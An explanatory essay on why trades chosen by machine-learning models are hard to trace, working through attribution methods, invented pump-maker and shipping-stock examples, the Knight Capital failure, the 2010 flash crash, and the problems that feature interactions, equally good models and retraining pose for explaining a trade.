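# The black box problem in AI-assisted stock investment: tracing an AI system's trades and acting when a position fails

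## From data to trade, and what it means to trace a decision

The black box problem in stock investment is the difficulty of saying why a machine-learning model chose a particular stock, or why a fund ended up with so much of it. This matters most after a loss, when the fund manager's clients, risk officers and regulators may all want to know the reason for the trade. The firm can ask an analyst why they picked a stock, and may have a memo on it, but when a model made the choice, the firm has only the program, some data and the number the model produced.

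A learned model turns data into forecasts or trades using a rule that an algorithm fitted to past data, not one that a person wrote. Some learned models are also opaque, meaning that nobody can reduce their calculations to reasons a person can follow. People usually call these models "black boxes", which is slightly misleading because an engineer can inspect every calculation.

Some people say that nobody can trace an AI system's trades at all. Whether they are right depends on which part of the investment process they mean and what they would accept as an explanation of a trade.

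### One stock, from data to fill

In this invented example, a fund has $500 million and the shares of a company that makes industrial pumps trade at $40. The process starts with data such as share prices, company accounts, analysts' estimates and perhaps the text of news stories. A program turns the data into features, the model's inputs. One feature might be the price-to-book ratio, which is the share price divided by the company's accounting value per share. Another might be the stock's return over the past year (its percentage gain or loss, including dividends). The model uses the features to forecast that the stock will return 1% more over the next month than the risk-free rate, which is what cash earns in short-term government bills.

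A forecast is not yet a trade. The optimiser is the program that turns forecasts, risk estimates, costs and limits into position sizes, a position being the amount of a stock that the fund holds. The usual measure of risk is volatility, the standard deviation of returns; suppose it is 8% a month for the pump maker. For one stock taken alone, and leaving out trading costs, the optimiser computes the weight w (the fraction of the fund's money) that maximises

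μw − ½λσ²w²

where μ is the forecast, σ is the volatility and λ is a number, chosen by a person, for how heavily risk counts against return. The solution is w = μ / (λσ²). With λ at 50 that gives 0.01 / (50 × 0.0064), or about 3.1% of the fund. But this fund has a rule against putting more than 2% into any one stock, so the position comes out at $10 million, or 250,000 shares.

Because of that limit, any forecast above 0.64% would have produced the same purchase. The model chose the direction of the trade, but a rule set by a person determined its size, so an investigator who looks only inside the model will miss how the size was set. Real optimisers are harder to trace because they size all the stocks at once, allow for the tendency of some to fall together, and often work relative to a benchmark, the index (such as the S&P 500) against which clients judge the fund. The size of the pump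 position may therefore depend partly on what else the fund held that day.

The next step is to place the order. Buying 250,000 shares at once would push the price up, so an execution program splits the purchase, called the parent order, into small child orders and sends them out over the day. Each completed purchase is called a fill. Suppose the fills average $40.10, so the fund pays $25,000 more than it would have at $40. A month later the stock is at $34, and the fund has lost $1.525 million on it, about 0.3% of its assets. A stop-loss is a rule that closes a position once its loss reaches a set size. With a 10% threshold, it would have triggered a sale near $36. Managers apply a similar idea to the whole fund when they watch its drawdown, the fall in value from the last peak.

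Learned models can be used at more than one link of this chain. *Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Bartram, Branke and Motahari, 2020) describes AI techniques for forecasting returns, forecasting risk and constructing portfolios. People can also intervene at every link. They choose the data and the features. They can discard a forecast because they know of a lawsuit that the data do not cover. They set λ and the 2% limit, and they can refuse the order.

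The European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, classifies trading as algorithmic if a computer algorithm determines any single parameter of the order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader approves each order before it goes out. This definition appears in ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is guidance and not binding law. A trade falls outside the definition if the algorithm only alerts a trader to an opportunity and no algorithm handles the execution either.

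The briefing also describes two kinds of block. A hard block stops any order beyond a set price, value or volume, and a trader may not override it alone. A soft block warns the trader, who may proceed after actively confirming. ESMA expects firms to apply value and volume limits to parent orders as well as child orders, because child orders that each look harmless can add up to a very large mistake. For anyone tracing a trade later, each block marks a point where a person may have intervened, or may have had the chance to and let the order proceed.

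### What sort of system made the forecast

The oldest kind of system follows hand-written rules, such as buying a stock if its price-to-book ratio is below 1 and its debt is low. A person chose the thresholds and usually had a reason for them before writing the rules.

A linear factor model forecasts a stock's returns from factors, which are characteristics, such as size or cheapness, that many stocks share and that move their returns together. The forecast is a weighted sum, so anyone can multiply a factor's weight by the stock's value on that factor to see how much it added to the forecast. Many of these models are learned, because an algorithm fits their weights to past data, but they are not opaque.

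Boosted trees are built from decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (is the stock cheap? has it fallen this year?) that ends in a number. The algorithm builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. A person can read any one tree, but the sum of five hundred is hard to follow.

A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function after each. The effect of a stock's cheapness on the forecast can then depend on its debt, its past returns and all the other features at once.

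A language-model agent is a neural network trained on text and connected to tools that let it look up data and place orders. It takes instructions and gives reasons in plain English, but those reasons may not match the calculations behind the trade. It can also give different answers to the same input. ESMA expects firms to allow for such non-deterministic signals when they set order limits, according to the law firm Macfarlanes in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*.

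Wilson (2025), in *Explainable AI in Finance*, classes rule-based systems, linear regression and single decision trees as interpretable, and deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and ensembles (combinations of many models, such as boosted trees) as black boxes. This division is only a fair first guess at how hard a decision will be to trace, because a single tree with two thousand branches is also hard to follow.

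High-frequency trading may or may not use a learned model. Its programs react faster than any person could, often hold positions for seconds or less, and send far more orders than they fill. This produces an enormous record, but the speed doesn't make that record unreadable. A model is learned if its rule came from data, however fast it trades. A market maker, a firm that quotes a buying price and a selling price and earns the gap between them, may trade in microseconds on rules that its engineers wrote by hand, while a neural network may reshuffle a pension fund's shares once a month. A boosted-tree model that forecasts the next second's price is both learned and high-frequency. In the survey behind ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), EU firms reported three uses of AI in high-frequency trading and ten in algorithmic trading more broadly.

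### Four questions inside "why did it buy that?"

Suppose the fund's largest client calls to ask why the system bought the pump maker's stock. The client could mean at least four things.

One is what happened: which data had arrived by that morning, which version of the model ran, what it forecast, which limit applied, and when and at what price the orders filled. These are matters of record. If the firm stored the inputs and the model, it can also try to reproduce the decision by running the same version on the same inputs, which is called a replay. Accounting for the loss belongs here too. Performance attribution divides a portfolio's return among the decisions or exposures that produced it, and it might show that a fall in most industrial stocks that month pulled the pump maker down too.

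The client might instead want to know which inputs drove the model's forecast. Feature attribution divides the model's output among its features. For a linear model this is arithmetic. Cheapness added 0.7 percentage points to the forecast, last year's poor return added 0.5, and high debt subtracted 0.2, for a total of 1%. An opaque model requires a method such as Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every possible order of adding the features. Either way, the result describes the model and doesn't show whether it forecasts stocks well.

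Tracing a decision can also mean looking for the economic reason a cheap pump maker should do well after a bad year. Perhaps investors overreact to bad news, or perhaps they demand extra return for owning companies that suffer in recessions. We can't tell from the 0.7 points whether either explanation is true. The algorithm found that cheap stocks had tended to rise, but it would have fitted a coincidence in the data just as readily. People can always come up with an explanation afterwards, so having one is little evidence that it is true. Human stock-pickers have the same problem, though they tend to offer explanations before the trade as well.

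The last possibility is that the client wants to know whether the loss was bad luck. Here even a perfect understanding of the model doesn't help much. Assume the forecast was exactly right, that returns follow a bell curve, and that the true average was 1% a month with volatility of 8%. The stock would still do worse than cash in about 45% of months. A fall as bad as the one from $40.10 to $34 would have a chance of about 2%, so a fund with a hundred such positions should expect two of them every month. (Real stock returns have more extreme months than a bell curve allows, which makes big losses less surprising still.)

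Bad forecasts can make money by luck and good ones can lose it, so one losing trade is almost no evidence about a forecast's quality. Ruling out luck takes a long record. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that return. For the pump forecast it is 1/8 a month, or about 0.43 a year. As a rule of thumb, a record needs (2/S)² years, where S is the yearly Sharpe ratio, before that average return is two standard errors above zero. That is about 21 years for a bet like this one, and four years for a fund with a Sharpe ratio of 1.

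The claim that nobody can trace an AI trade is weakest when the client wants to know what happened, and much stronger when the client wants an economic reason for the trade. A firm that answers the wrong question can give the client many accurate documents without telling them anything they wanted to know.

### Opacity and three things people mistake for it

Wilson defines the black-box problem as arising when deep-learning systems become so complex that even their developers cannot fully explain how they reach a decision. Complexity is the usual cause of opacity, but a large model can be easier to explain than a small one. A linear model with 400 factors has too many for anyone to keep in mind, but its output is the sum of their contributions, so an analyst can summarize it by listing the ten largest. A much smaller neural network may be impossible to summarize this way, because the effect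 of each feature changes with the values of the others.

Trade secrecy is a different obstacle, because someone may be able to explain the model but decline to. Wilson notes that proprietary concerns may keep firms from explaining their systems fully even to regulators. The issue comes up often because many firms buy their models from others. Outside developers built 57% of the AI models in ESMA's survey, though most of those do office work rather than trading. Under ESMA's briefing, an investment firm remains fully responsible for a trading algorithm it buys, and its contracts should secure enough access to show compliance. A secret rule may be very simple, and lawyers can sometimes obtain it, but a contract can't provide a short explanation of a network if none exists.

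Missing records are the most mundane obstacle to tracing a decision, but they can make it impossible for any system, even one that runs on three hand-written rules. The firm may have retrained the model in March and overwritten February's version, or the data supplier may have corrected the pump maker's accounts and kept no copy of the old figures. According to ESMA's briefing, firms must timestamp, approve and record every material change to a trading algorithm, and retraining is among the changes that call for a fresh test. The briefing also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Firms can avoid gaps in their records by consistently storing old versions of their models and data. When a firm says it can't explain a trade because its model is a black box, it is worth first checking whether it kept these records.

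### How far funds let models decide

In a survey by the Alternative Investment Management Association (AIMA), 95% of fund managers used generative AI in their work, up from 86% in 2023, as Pai (2025) reported in *Hedge funds accelerate Gen AI adoption as investor scrutiny rises, AIMA finds*. That figure includes uses such as drafting emails. AIMA, a trade body for hedge funds (lightly restricted funds for large or wealthy investors), surveyed 150 managers with an estimated $788 billion, according to its *Front‑office Gen AI adoption shifts from ‘if’ to ‘when’*.

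Far fewer asset managers give AI authority over decisions than use it for analysis. The consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers in February 2026. In Mercer's *AI is boosting asset managers’ investment operations* (2026), 55% of firms have built AI into at least one investment process, 68% use it as a partner for insight and analysis, and 5% give it autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over recommendations or trades. Mercer's *Moving Beyond the AI Pitch*, based on the same survey, puts the figure for decision-making at 6% and reports that AI is common in research and signal generation but far rarer in portfolio construction and execution.

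Those low numbers probably understate what models do. A signal is a forecast or something close to it. If a firm feeds its signals straight into an optimiser, the model has in effect chosen the stocks, whichever use the firm reported. That isn't the case when an analyst reads the signal and then makes her own decision.

ESMA ran into this problem in *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), which searched the documents of 44,000 EU funds. It found 145 funds that described using AI or machine learning to invest, and judged AI to be the main driver of decisions in only about 30% of them, mostly small ones. That judgement depended on the documents' wording. ESMA counted a fund that invested "primarily" through an AI scoring model but not one that used machine learning "to help identify stocks", even though the two could be using much the same software.

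The pattern is similar among American hedge funds. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) finds steady growth in AI-driven investing since the early 2010s, mainly among hedge funds. It counts a fund only if its strategy description explicitly mentions AI techniques for prediction and trading signals, so it could miss secretive funds. By that count, AI-driven funds made up about 2.7% of the sample in 2023 and held about $12 billion in 2024, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). Most of them follow macro strategies, which bet on broad movements in currencies, bonds and whole markets, so fewer still pick individual stocks. For *AI in Active Fund Management*, the fund-research company Morningstar searched its analysts' notes from 2019 to 2026 and found meaningful adoption at fewer than 20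 firms, most of them long-established quantitative managers.

Language-model agents that trade alone are still mostly a public experiment. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, from May 2026, describes a contest called Alpha Arena in which eight models traded US technology stocks for two weeks at a time, with $10,000 each, under four sets of rules. Only six of the 32 results were profitable. Given the same prompt, one model made 158 trades and another made 1,418. One mostly went long (bought in the hope of a rise), another readily went short (sold borrowed shares in the hope of a fall), and a third used heavy leverage (borrowed money). Two weeks is far too short to judge skill, and newer models have come out since. At the established funds, a person still oversees the model's trading, though managers such as Martin Lueck and Cliff Asness disagree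 about how much of the model that person needs to understand.

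## How losses are traced in conventional and high-frequency trading

Fund managers traced losses long before any of them used a learned model, and people who make the usual complaint about AI trading assume that the older methods work well. Some of these methods divide a return into parts and can be applied to any portfolio, no matter who or what chose the stocks. Others reconstruct what a trading program did from its code and orders. Both kinds leave more unexplained than people tend to remember when they compare them with AI.

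### Splitting a shortfall against the benchmark

Brinson attribution compares a portfolio with its benchmark one sector at a time. It takes its name from the fund manager Gary Brinson, who published it with colleagues in the 1980s. For each sector, let w be the portfolio's weight and W the benchmark's, and let r and R be the returns that the portfolio and the benchmark earned in that sector. The analyst computes these amounts and adds each of them up over all the sectors:

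allocation = (w − W) × R

selection = W × (r − R)

interaction = (w − W) × (r − R)

Allocation is the effect of holding more or less of a sector than the benchmark does. Selection is the effect of holding different stocks within the sector, and interaction is the extra effect of doing both at once. The three effects always add up to wr − WR, the gap between the portfolio's return and the benchmark's.

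Suppose a portfolio holds 60% technology and 40% utilities, and its benchmark holds half of each. The portfolio's technology stocks return −8% and the benchmark's −5%, while the portfolio's utilities return 2% and the benchmark's 1%. The portfolio as a whole loses 4% and the benchmark loses 2%. The shortfall of 2 percentage points splits like this:

| | Allocation | Selection | Interaction | Total |
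|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.3 | −2.3 |
| Utilities | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Portfolio | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −2.0 |

The largest single item is the choice of technology stocks, which subtracted 1.5 points. The arithmetic is exact, but some of the split depends on convention. Many firms add interaction to selection, reasoning that managers choose sector weights before stocks. Selection then subtracts 1.4 points and allocation 0.6, so stock-picking looks like the main problem. If the firm adds interaction to allocation instead, each subtracts 1.0.

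Firms also differ over how to judge a sector. The formula above attributes a loss of only 0.1 points to holding too little in utilities, because utilities returned just 1%. But utilities beat the benchmark by 3 points, so the underweight looks worse relative to the benchmark. A common variant therefore replaces R in the allocation formula with R minus the benchmark's total return. The allocation total is still −0.6, but each sector now accounts for half of it.

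More seriously, the categories may not match any decision that anyone made. A manager who buys companies one at a time, with no view on sectors, may end up with 60% in technology. The analyst will still report an allocation effect of −0.6, as if the manager had bet on technology. And the −1.5 for technology stocks could reflect an accounting fraud at one company or a mild disappointment at twenty. Brinson attribution locates the loss within the portfolio, but someone still has to find out what caused it.

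### Factor regression and what it leaves over

Sectors are a crude way to group stocks, since a cheap software company may move more closely with cheap banks than with expensive software companies. Factor regression uses factors instead. An analyst takes a stock's past returns, often five years of monthly ones, and fits the equation

r = α + β₁F₁ + β₂F₂ + … + ε

Here r is the stock's return above the risk-free rate in a given month, and each F is the return on a factor in that month. For the size factor, F is the return on small companies' shares minus the return on large companies' shares. Each β is the stock's sensitivity to a factor, and α is the average return that the factors don't account for. The residual, ε, is the part of that month's return left over after the other terms.

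Shares of the pump maker from the earlier example fell from $40.10 to $34, or 15.2%. Suppose the regression gives the stock an α of zero and sensitivities of 1.2 to the market, 0.5 to size and 0.8 to cheapness. In the month of the loss, the market fell 5%, small companies did 2 points worse than large ones, and cheap companies did 3 points worse than expensive ones. Ignoring the small return on cash, the market accounts for 6.0 points of the fall, size for 1.0 and cheapness for 2.4. Together they account for 9.4 points, leaving a residual of −5.8 points, or about $580,000 of the fund's $1.525 million loss.

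The residual may reflect the company's own bad news, such as a lost contract, but it also contains every influence that the analyst left out. Suppose machinery makers as a group did 4 points worse than the three factors imply. Adding a machinery factor with a sensitivity of 1 would cut the residual to −1.8 (if the other sensitivities stayed the same), even though the analyst would have learned nothing new about the company. A residual can also include the effect of other funds selling the same stocks, which hurt many quantitative funds in August 2007.

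The sensitivities are estimates. If the true sensitivity to the market is 1.0 rather than 1.2, one percentage point of the loss moves from the market to the residual. Even a perfect estimate would show only that the pump maker's stock tends to fall when the market does, not why the market fell or why this company is so sensitive to it.

### When the forecast is a weighted sum

Neither method addresses why the fund bought the stock in the first place. If a linear model made the forecast, though, that part is easy. The forecast is

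b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where b₀ is a constant (zero in the pump maker's case), each x is a feature and each other b is its coefficient, the weight that the fitting algorithm gave it. Analysts often measure each feature in standard deviations from the average stock, so that zero means average. The 0.7 percentage points that cheapness added to the pump maker's forecast would be a coefficient of 0.5 times 1.4, if the stock was 1.4 standard deviations cheaper than average.

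Contributions like this one are exact, which is very useful for an investigation. Changing one feature changes the forecast by the coefficient times the change, whatever the values of the other features. Suppose the data supplier had used an out-of-date figure for the company's accounting value, and the pump maker was only 0.4 standard deviations cheaper than average. The forecast should then have been 0.5% rather than 1%. That is below the 0.64% at which the fund's 2% limit starts to restrict the position, so the optimiser's formula would have given a position of about $7.8 million instead of $10 million. At the same prices, the fund would have lost about $330,000 less. An analyst can work this out on paper and trace that part of the loss to one wrong number in the supplier's file.

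This model's forecast can be divided exactly among its features. But stocks are often cheap because they have done badly over the past year, so the algorithm may not cleanly separate the effect of cheapness from the effect of past returns. If engineers refit the model on slightly different years, much of the weight could move from one feature to the other while the forecasts barely change. Dividing a forecast of +1% also cannot account for a return of −15%. It explains why the system bought the stock, but not why the stock fell.

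### Asking the person who picked it

If a person picked the stock, the investigator can read the analyst's memo and ask her about it. Her reasons feel much more satisfying than a list of coefficients, but they may be rationalisations, made up after she reached the decision some other way. She may have liked the chief executive, or noticed that a rival fund owned the stock, and then written about valuation because that is what her investment committee wants to read. She needn't be lying, since people often don't know what swayed them.

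An explanation the manager gives only after the loss is even less reliable, because by then she knows how things turned out and her job may depend on the answer. A memo dated before the loss is better evidence because it commits her to claims that others can check, such as that pump orders would recover by spring. An investigator can also compare her explanation with her other trades. If she says she buys cheap companies with little debt, the investigator can check whether her last two hundred purchases were in fact cheaper and less indebted than the stocks she passed over.

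However, nobody can replay her decision, because she can't look at the pump maker again without knowing what happened next. Some learned models can be replayed, which makes them considerably easier to trace in this respect than the people they replaced.

### Following a program's orders

A high-frequency firm often ends the day holding almost nothing, so sector weights and monthly factor returns are of little use to it. It can instead split the result of each trade into parts. Suppose a market maker buys 1,000 shares at $39.99 when the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices is $40.00, a gain of $10 relative to the midpoint. Ten seconds later the midpoint has fallen to $39.97, which costs the firm $30, so the trade has lost $20 before fees. By adding up these amounts by stock, exchange and time of day, engineers can find where a loss is concentrated. They might find, for example,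 that prices have moved against the firm unusually often since Tuesday, but only on one exchange.

The fastest trading is also the easiest to distinguish from luck, because it produces so many trades. By the (2/S)² rule of thumb, a firm with a yearly Sharpe ratio (S) of 10 needs only about two weeks of results to show that its average return is probably not luck.

An engineer traces a bad order by working backwards. She matches the fill to its child order and the child order to its parent, then looks up which version of the code was running on that server at the time, and with which settings. Settings can matter as much as code, as they did at the hedge fund Two Sigma when an employee altered some of them without permission. She then lines up the program's log with the recorded market data to see which prices the program had received, and replays the decision. If people wrote the rules by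 hand, she can step through the code to the line that sent the order, and may well find a colleague's note explaining why it is there.

Clock errors can make it hard to trace what a trading program responded to. Suppose the exchange recorded a price change at 200 microseconds past ten o'clock, while the firm's log shows the program responding at 150 microseconds past. The program can't have responded to a price that didn't exist yet, so one of the clocks is probably wrong. Until an engineer knows the size of the error, she can't tell whether the program was reacting to that price or to an earlier one.

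### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Firms rarely publish this kind of investigation, but regulators sometimes do. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published one about Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Knight lost over $460 million because of a software fault on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the events that led to the loss back to 2003.

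In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers that sent orders to the market. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. In the summer of 2012, Knight wrote code to replace Power Peg, for use in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the code on July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and no one checked the work.

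When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which had no working counter to stop it and kept sending child orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced over 4 million fills in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 fills per order. By then, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short another $3.15 billion.

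Knight struggled to trace the fault while it was happening. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from because the account collected them from several sources. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, presumably because they suspected it was the cause, and Power Peg started up on those servers too.

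This mistake is also strong evidence that the SEC found the right cause, because it created a clean experiment of a kind that investigators of trading losses almost never get. Only the server without the new code failed at first, and when the engineers removed that code from the other servers, they failed in the same way.

It is less clear which failure was to blame. The SEC thought that a second technician's check could have prevented the event, and that retesting in 2005 could have exposed the missing counter. It also criticised Knight for having no automatic block on orders once the firm's total exposure passed a set limit. The SEC had reason to concentrate on checks and limits, because it was enforcing a rule that requires brokers to have them. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It traced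 the loss to that fault and fixed it, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

The SEC issued its order in October 2013, more than fourteen months after the event. Knight agreed to pay $12 million and settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

### The flash crash of May 2010

Everything that needed explaining at Knight had happened inside one firm's software, but after the crash of May 6, 2010, regulators had to explain the behaviour of a whole market. According to the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the main American share indices fell about 5% in five minutes and then rebounded. More than 300 stocks and exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade on an exchange) fell by over 60%, and some shares that had been worth $30 or more sold for a penny or less.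 *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) notes that no economic news could explain the pattern.

Many traders suspected that buyers had suddenly withdrawn. To check this, investigators needed thousands of stocks' order books, which list the outstanding offers to buy and sell at each price. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, released a preliminary report after twelve days (SEC, 2010), but they couldn't yet identify a cause.

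By early July the CFTC had a second-by-second account of one market, the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index. Share trading took much longer to reconstruct because it was spread across dozens of venues that kept records in different formats. The SEC's staff first tried to combine the existing audit trails, the records that exchanges and brokers keep of their orders. They couldn't reliably remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence, so they bought or requested order-book data from four exchanges and merged more than 5.3 billion records. The work took nearly five months and covered an estimated 90% of that day's activity.

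The only system that identified brokers' customers recorded the date of each trade but not the time, and the same customer could appear under different names at different brokers. To find out who had sold what and when, a regulator had to combine several data sets by hand, which could take many months.

The reconstruction established that offers to buy dried up first in the E-Mini and then in the shares. The final report, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), appeared on September 30. It described an automated program for selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts and how other trading algorithms behaved while it ran. The findings were those of the agencies' staffs, and the commissions took no view on them.

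In 2012 the SEC adopted a rule requiring the exchanges to plan a single audit trail with synchronised clocks, one identifier for each customer and the full history of every order. Firms would report this data by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. The SEC argued that regulators could probably have finished their analysis much sooner with such a trail. The rule covers shares and options but not futures, the market where buyers had disappeared first. It also doesn't require anyone to record why they placed an order.

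Better records wouldn't have ended the argument over what caused the crash. The CFTC later brought a case against Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader in London, for spoofing, which means placing orders to move the price without intending to fill them. In its complaint, the CFTC said that his activity "directly contributed" to the crash, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. Aldrich and colleagues reexamined the data and judged it "highly unlikely" that his spoofing caused the crash. They found the staff report's explanation consistent with the evidence, though they added caveats to any claim about causation.

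Traders normally buy a stock on the exchange where it is cheaper and sell it where it is more expensive, which brings the prices back together. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, offer what they call "suggestive evidence" that this trading broke down, so that a large seller on one exchange could reach only the buyers there. In INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, they report that prices diverged across exchanges just before the crash, and that the stocks where this happened first were also the first to crash. But whatever was about to cause the crash could also have driven the prices apart.

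Some of these explanations are compatible. A large sale may have done so much damage because spoofing had already made buyers nervous, or because the links between exchanges were failing. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* (2016) found the cause still unsettled almost six years later and suggested that it might be a combination. Testing whether the market would have crashed without Sarao's orders would require rerunning the afternoon without them, with every other trader free to respond differently, which is impossible. Knight, by contrast, could have tested its old code by putting it on a spare server and sending it an order.

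## Why a learned model breaks the usual methods

An engineer can run a learned model on a spare server too. If the firm kept the right version and inputs, she can replay the pump maker's purchase and get the same 1% forecast. Brinson attribution and factor regression also work as well as before. But she will have trouble finding an equivalent of the line of code that sent Knight's orders, because a neural network's forecast comes from thousands of weights or more. An algorithm set those weights together, and nobody documented what any of them does.

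This problem has several causes. Some make it impossible to determine how much each feature contributed to the forecast. With others, the contributions can be determined but do little to explain why the stock should have risen.

### Features that work together

Suppose a network forecasts the return of a shipping company. The company's shares are cheap, and they have momentum, meaning that they rose more than most over the past year. An engineer runs the network four times, replacing one feature, both or neither with the value for an average stock. She gets these forecasts:

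| | No momentum | Momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheap | 0% | 0% |
| Cheap | 1% | 4% |

Momentum's share of the 4% forecast depends on the order in which the engineer adds the two features. If she starts with an average stock and adds cheapness first, the forecast rises from zero to 1%, and adding momentum then raises it to 4%, so momentum's share is 3 points. If she adds momentum first, the forecast stays at zero until she adds cheapness, so she attributes all 4 points to cheapness. Both calculations describe the network correctly. Shapley values average over the two orders, but that is a convention for dividing the credit, much like the conventions for interaction in Brinson attribution, except that here the interaction accounts for 3 of the 4 points.

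Adding up what-if answers doesn't work either. Removing cheapness lowers the forecast by 4 points and removing momentum lowers it by 3, which makes 7 points for a forecast of 4%. Each answer is still valid by itself. If the data supplier sent the wrong accounts and the company wasn't cheap at all, the engineer can run the network again with the right number and find that the forecast should have been zero. Engineers can therefore trace a bad trade to bad data even when inputs interact, but they can't tell a client how much each input contributed, because no single amount exists.

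A person can add an interaction to a linear model as a feature, such as cheapness times momentum, and then read its coefficient. In a network, nobody has a list of the interactions, and there could be a great many. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, compared methods of forecasting American stock returns from data that included 94 characteristics of each company. Those characteristics form 4,371 pairs and 134,044 groups of three. Forbidding interactions would make forecasts worse, because Gu and colleagues traced the better forecasts of trees and neural networks to interactions that the other methods missed.

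A firm therefore has some room to choose its explanation. A fund that markets itself as buying undervalued stocks would presumably rather say it bought a stock because it was cheap than because its price was rising. Wilson describes explanation tools as "models of models" whose own methods shape what they reveal, so two tools can explain the same decision differently. She also cites research suggesting that AI providers may pick whichever tool suits them.

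### Features that can stand in for one another

Funds often feed a model several measures of the same thing. Let x₁ be how cheap a stock is relative to the company's assets and x₂ how cheap it is relative to its earnings, both in standard deviations from the average stock. Suppose that the two were almost equal for every stock in the training data. Then these four formulas (in percentage points) would have produced almost the same forecasts:

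x₁

x₂

½x₁ + ½x₂

5x₁ − 4x₂

For a stock with a score of 1 on both measures, all four formulas give a forecast of 1%. But the forecast comes entirely from the assets measure in the first formula and entirely from the earnings measure in the second. Anyone reading the fourth would conclude that the model favours stocks that are cheap relative to assets and strongly avoids stocks that are cheap relative to earnings. The algorithm had almost no basis in the data for choosing among the four.

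The choice of formula starts to matter when the two measures differ. If a company writes down the value of a factory, x₁ might be 0.8 while x₂ is 1.2. The first formula now forecasts 0.8%, the second 1.2%, the third 1% and the fourth −0.8%. Whether the fund buys the stock or avoids it therefore depends on which formula the model uses, even though all four gave the same forecasts in training.

These formulas are all linear, so an analyst can at least see the problem. She can add the two coefficients and report that cheapness contributed 1 point in total. Grouping features also helps with a neural network, but someone has to choose the groups, and it isn't obvious whether last year's return belongs with cheapness.

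Using a network also creates a problem for the many attribution methods that test a feature by replacing its value with values from other stocks and leaving everything else unchanged. When features are correlated, this produces companies that could hardly exist, such as one that is very cheap relative to its assets but very expensive relative to its earnings, sales and dividends. The network will still give a forecast for such a company, but the training data contained nothing to keep that forecast sensible. Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026), in *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*, cite earlier research showing that methods that treat correlated features as independent can mislead. They consider this a particular concern in finance, where trading signals and company characteristics can be strongly related.

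### Equally good models with different reasons

The same ambiguity can affect whole models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) says that for many real datasets, there are many equally good predictive models. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

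*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) takes the ten best models for each of 81 datasets and ranks the features by importance in each model. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranks first in one model and eleventh in another, although all ten models are almost equally accurate.

Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, found something similar with S&P 500 stocks. They combined four kinds of neural network with three training algorithms and trained each combination 13 times to forecast a stock's volatility on the next day. For 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations, they couldn't detect a difference in average accuracy. Yet the networks used past data differently. In one kind of network, one training algorithm produced forecasts that depended mostly on the last few days, while another gave more weight to earlier days. When the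 researchers built portfolios by ranking stocks on these forecasts, some required far more trading than others but had similar Sharpe ratios.

Failing to detect a difference between two models doesn't prove that they are equally good. None of the 66 pairs passed the strictest of the study's equivalence tests, though 45 passed the loosest. The study also concerns volatility, which is much easier to forecast than returns, but the weaker signal in returns is unlikely to make it easier to single out one best model.

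*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) warns that averaging many models, the natural remedy, may only recreate the problem, because many different averages may also fit the data well. Some evidence suggests that different models learn some of the same things. Liang and colleagues trained boosted trees and a neural network to trade American stocks and found that the features that helped one model's performance tended to help the other's.

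Despite these ties, an engineer can still investigate which inputs drove the pump maker's forecast, because the firm ran one particular model. But the client also wants to know why pump makers' shares should rise, and the ties make that much harder to answer. Suppose an equally accurate model would have bought the stock because of the company's low debt, and a third wouldn't have bought it at all. The reason the firm gives the client then depends on which model it happened to run, so it is weak evidence about why the shares should rise.

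### When the rule has changed since the trade

The pump maker's shares took a month to fall, and the firm may have retrained its model in the meantime. If the fund bought in February and an engineer analyses the trade in April with the retrained version, she will find out how that version would have assessed the trade. The explanation may sound convincing, but an earlier version made the decision to buy.

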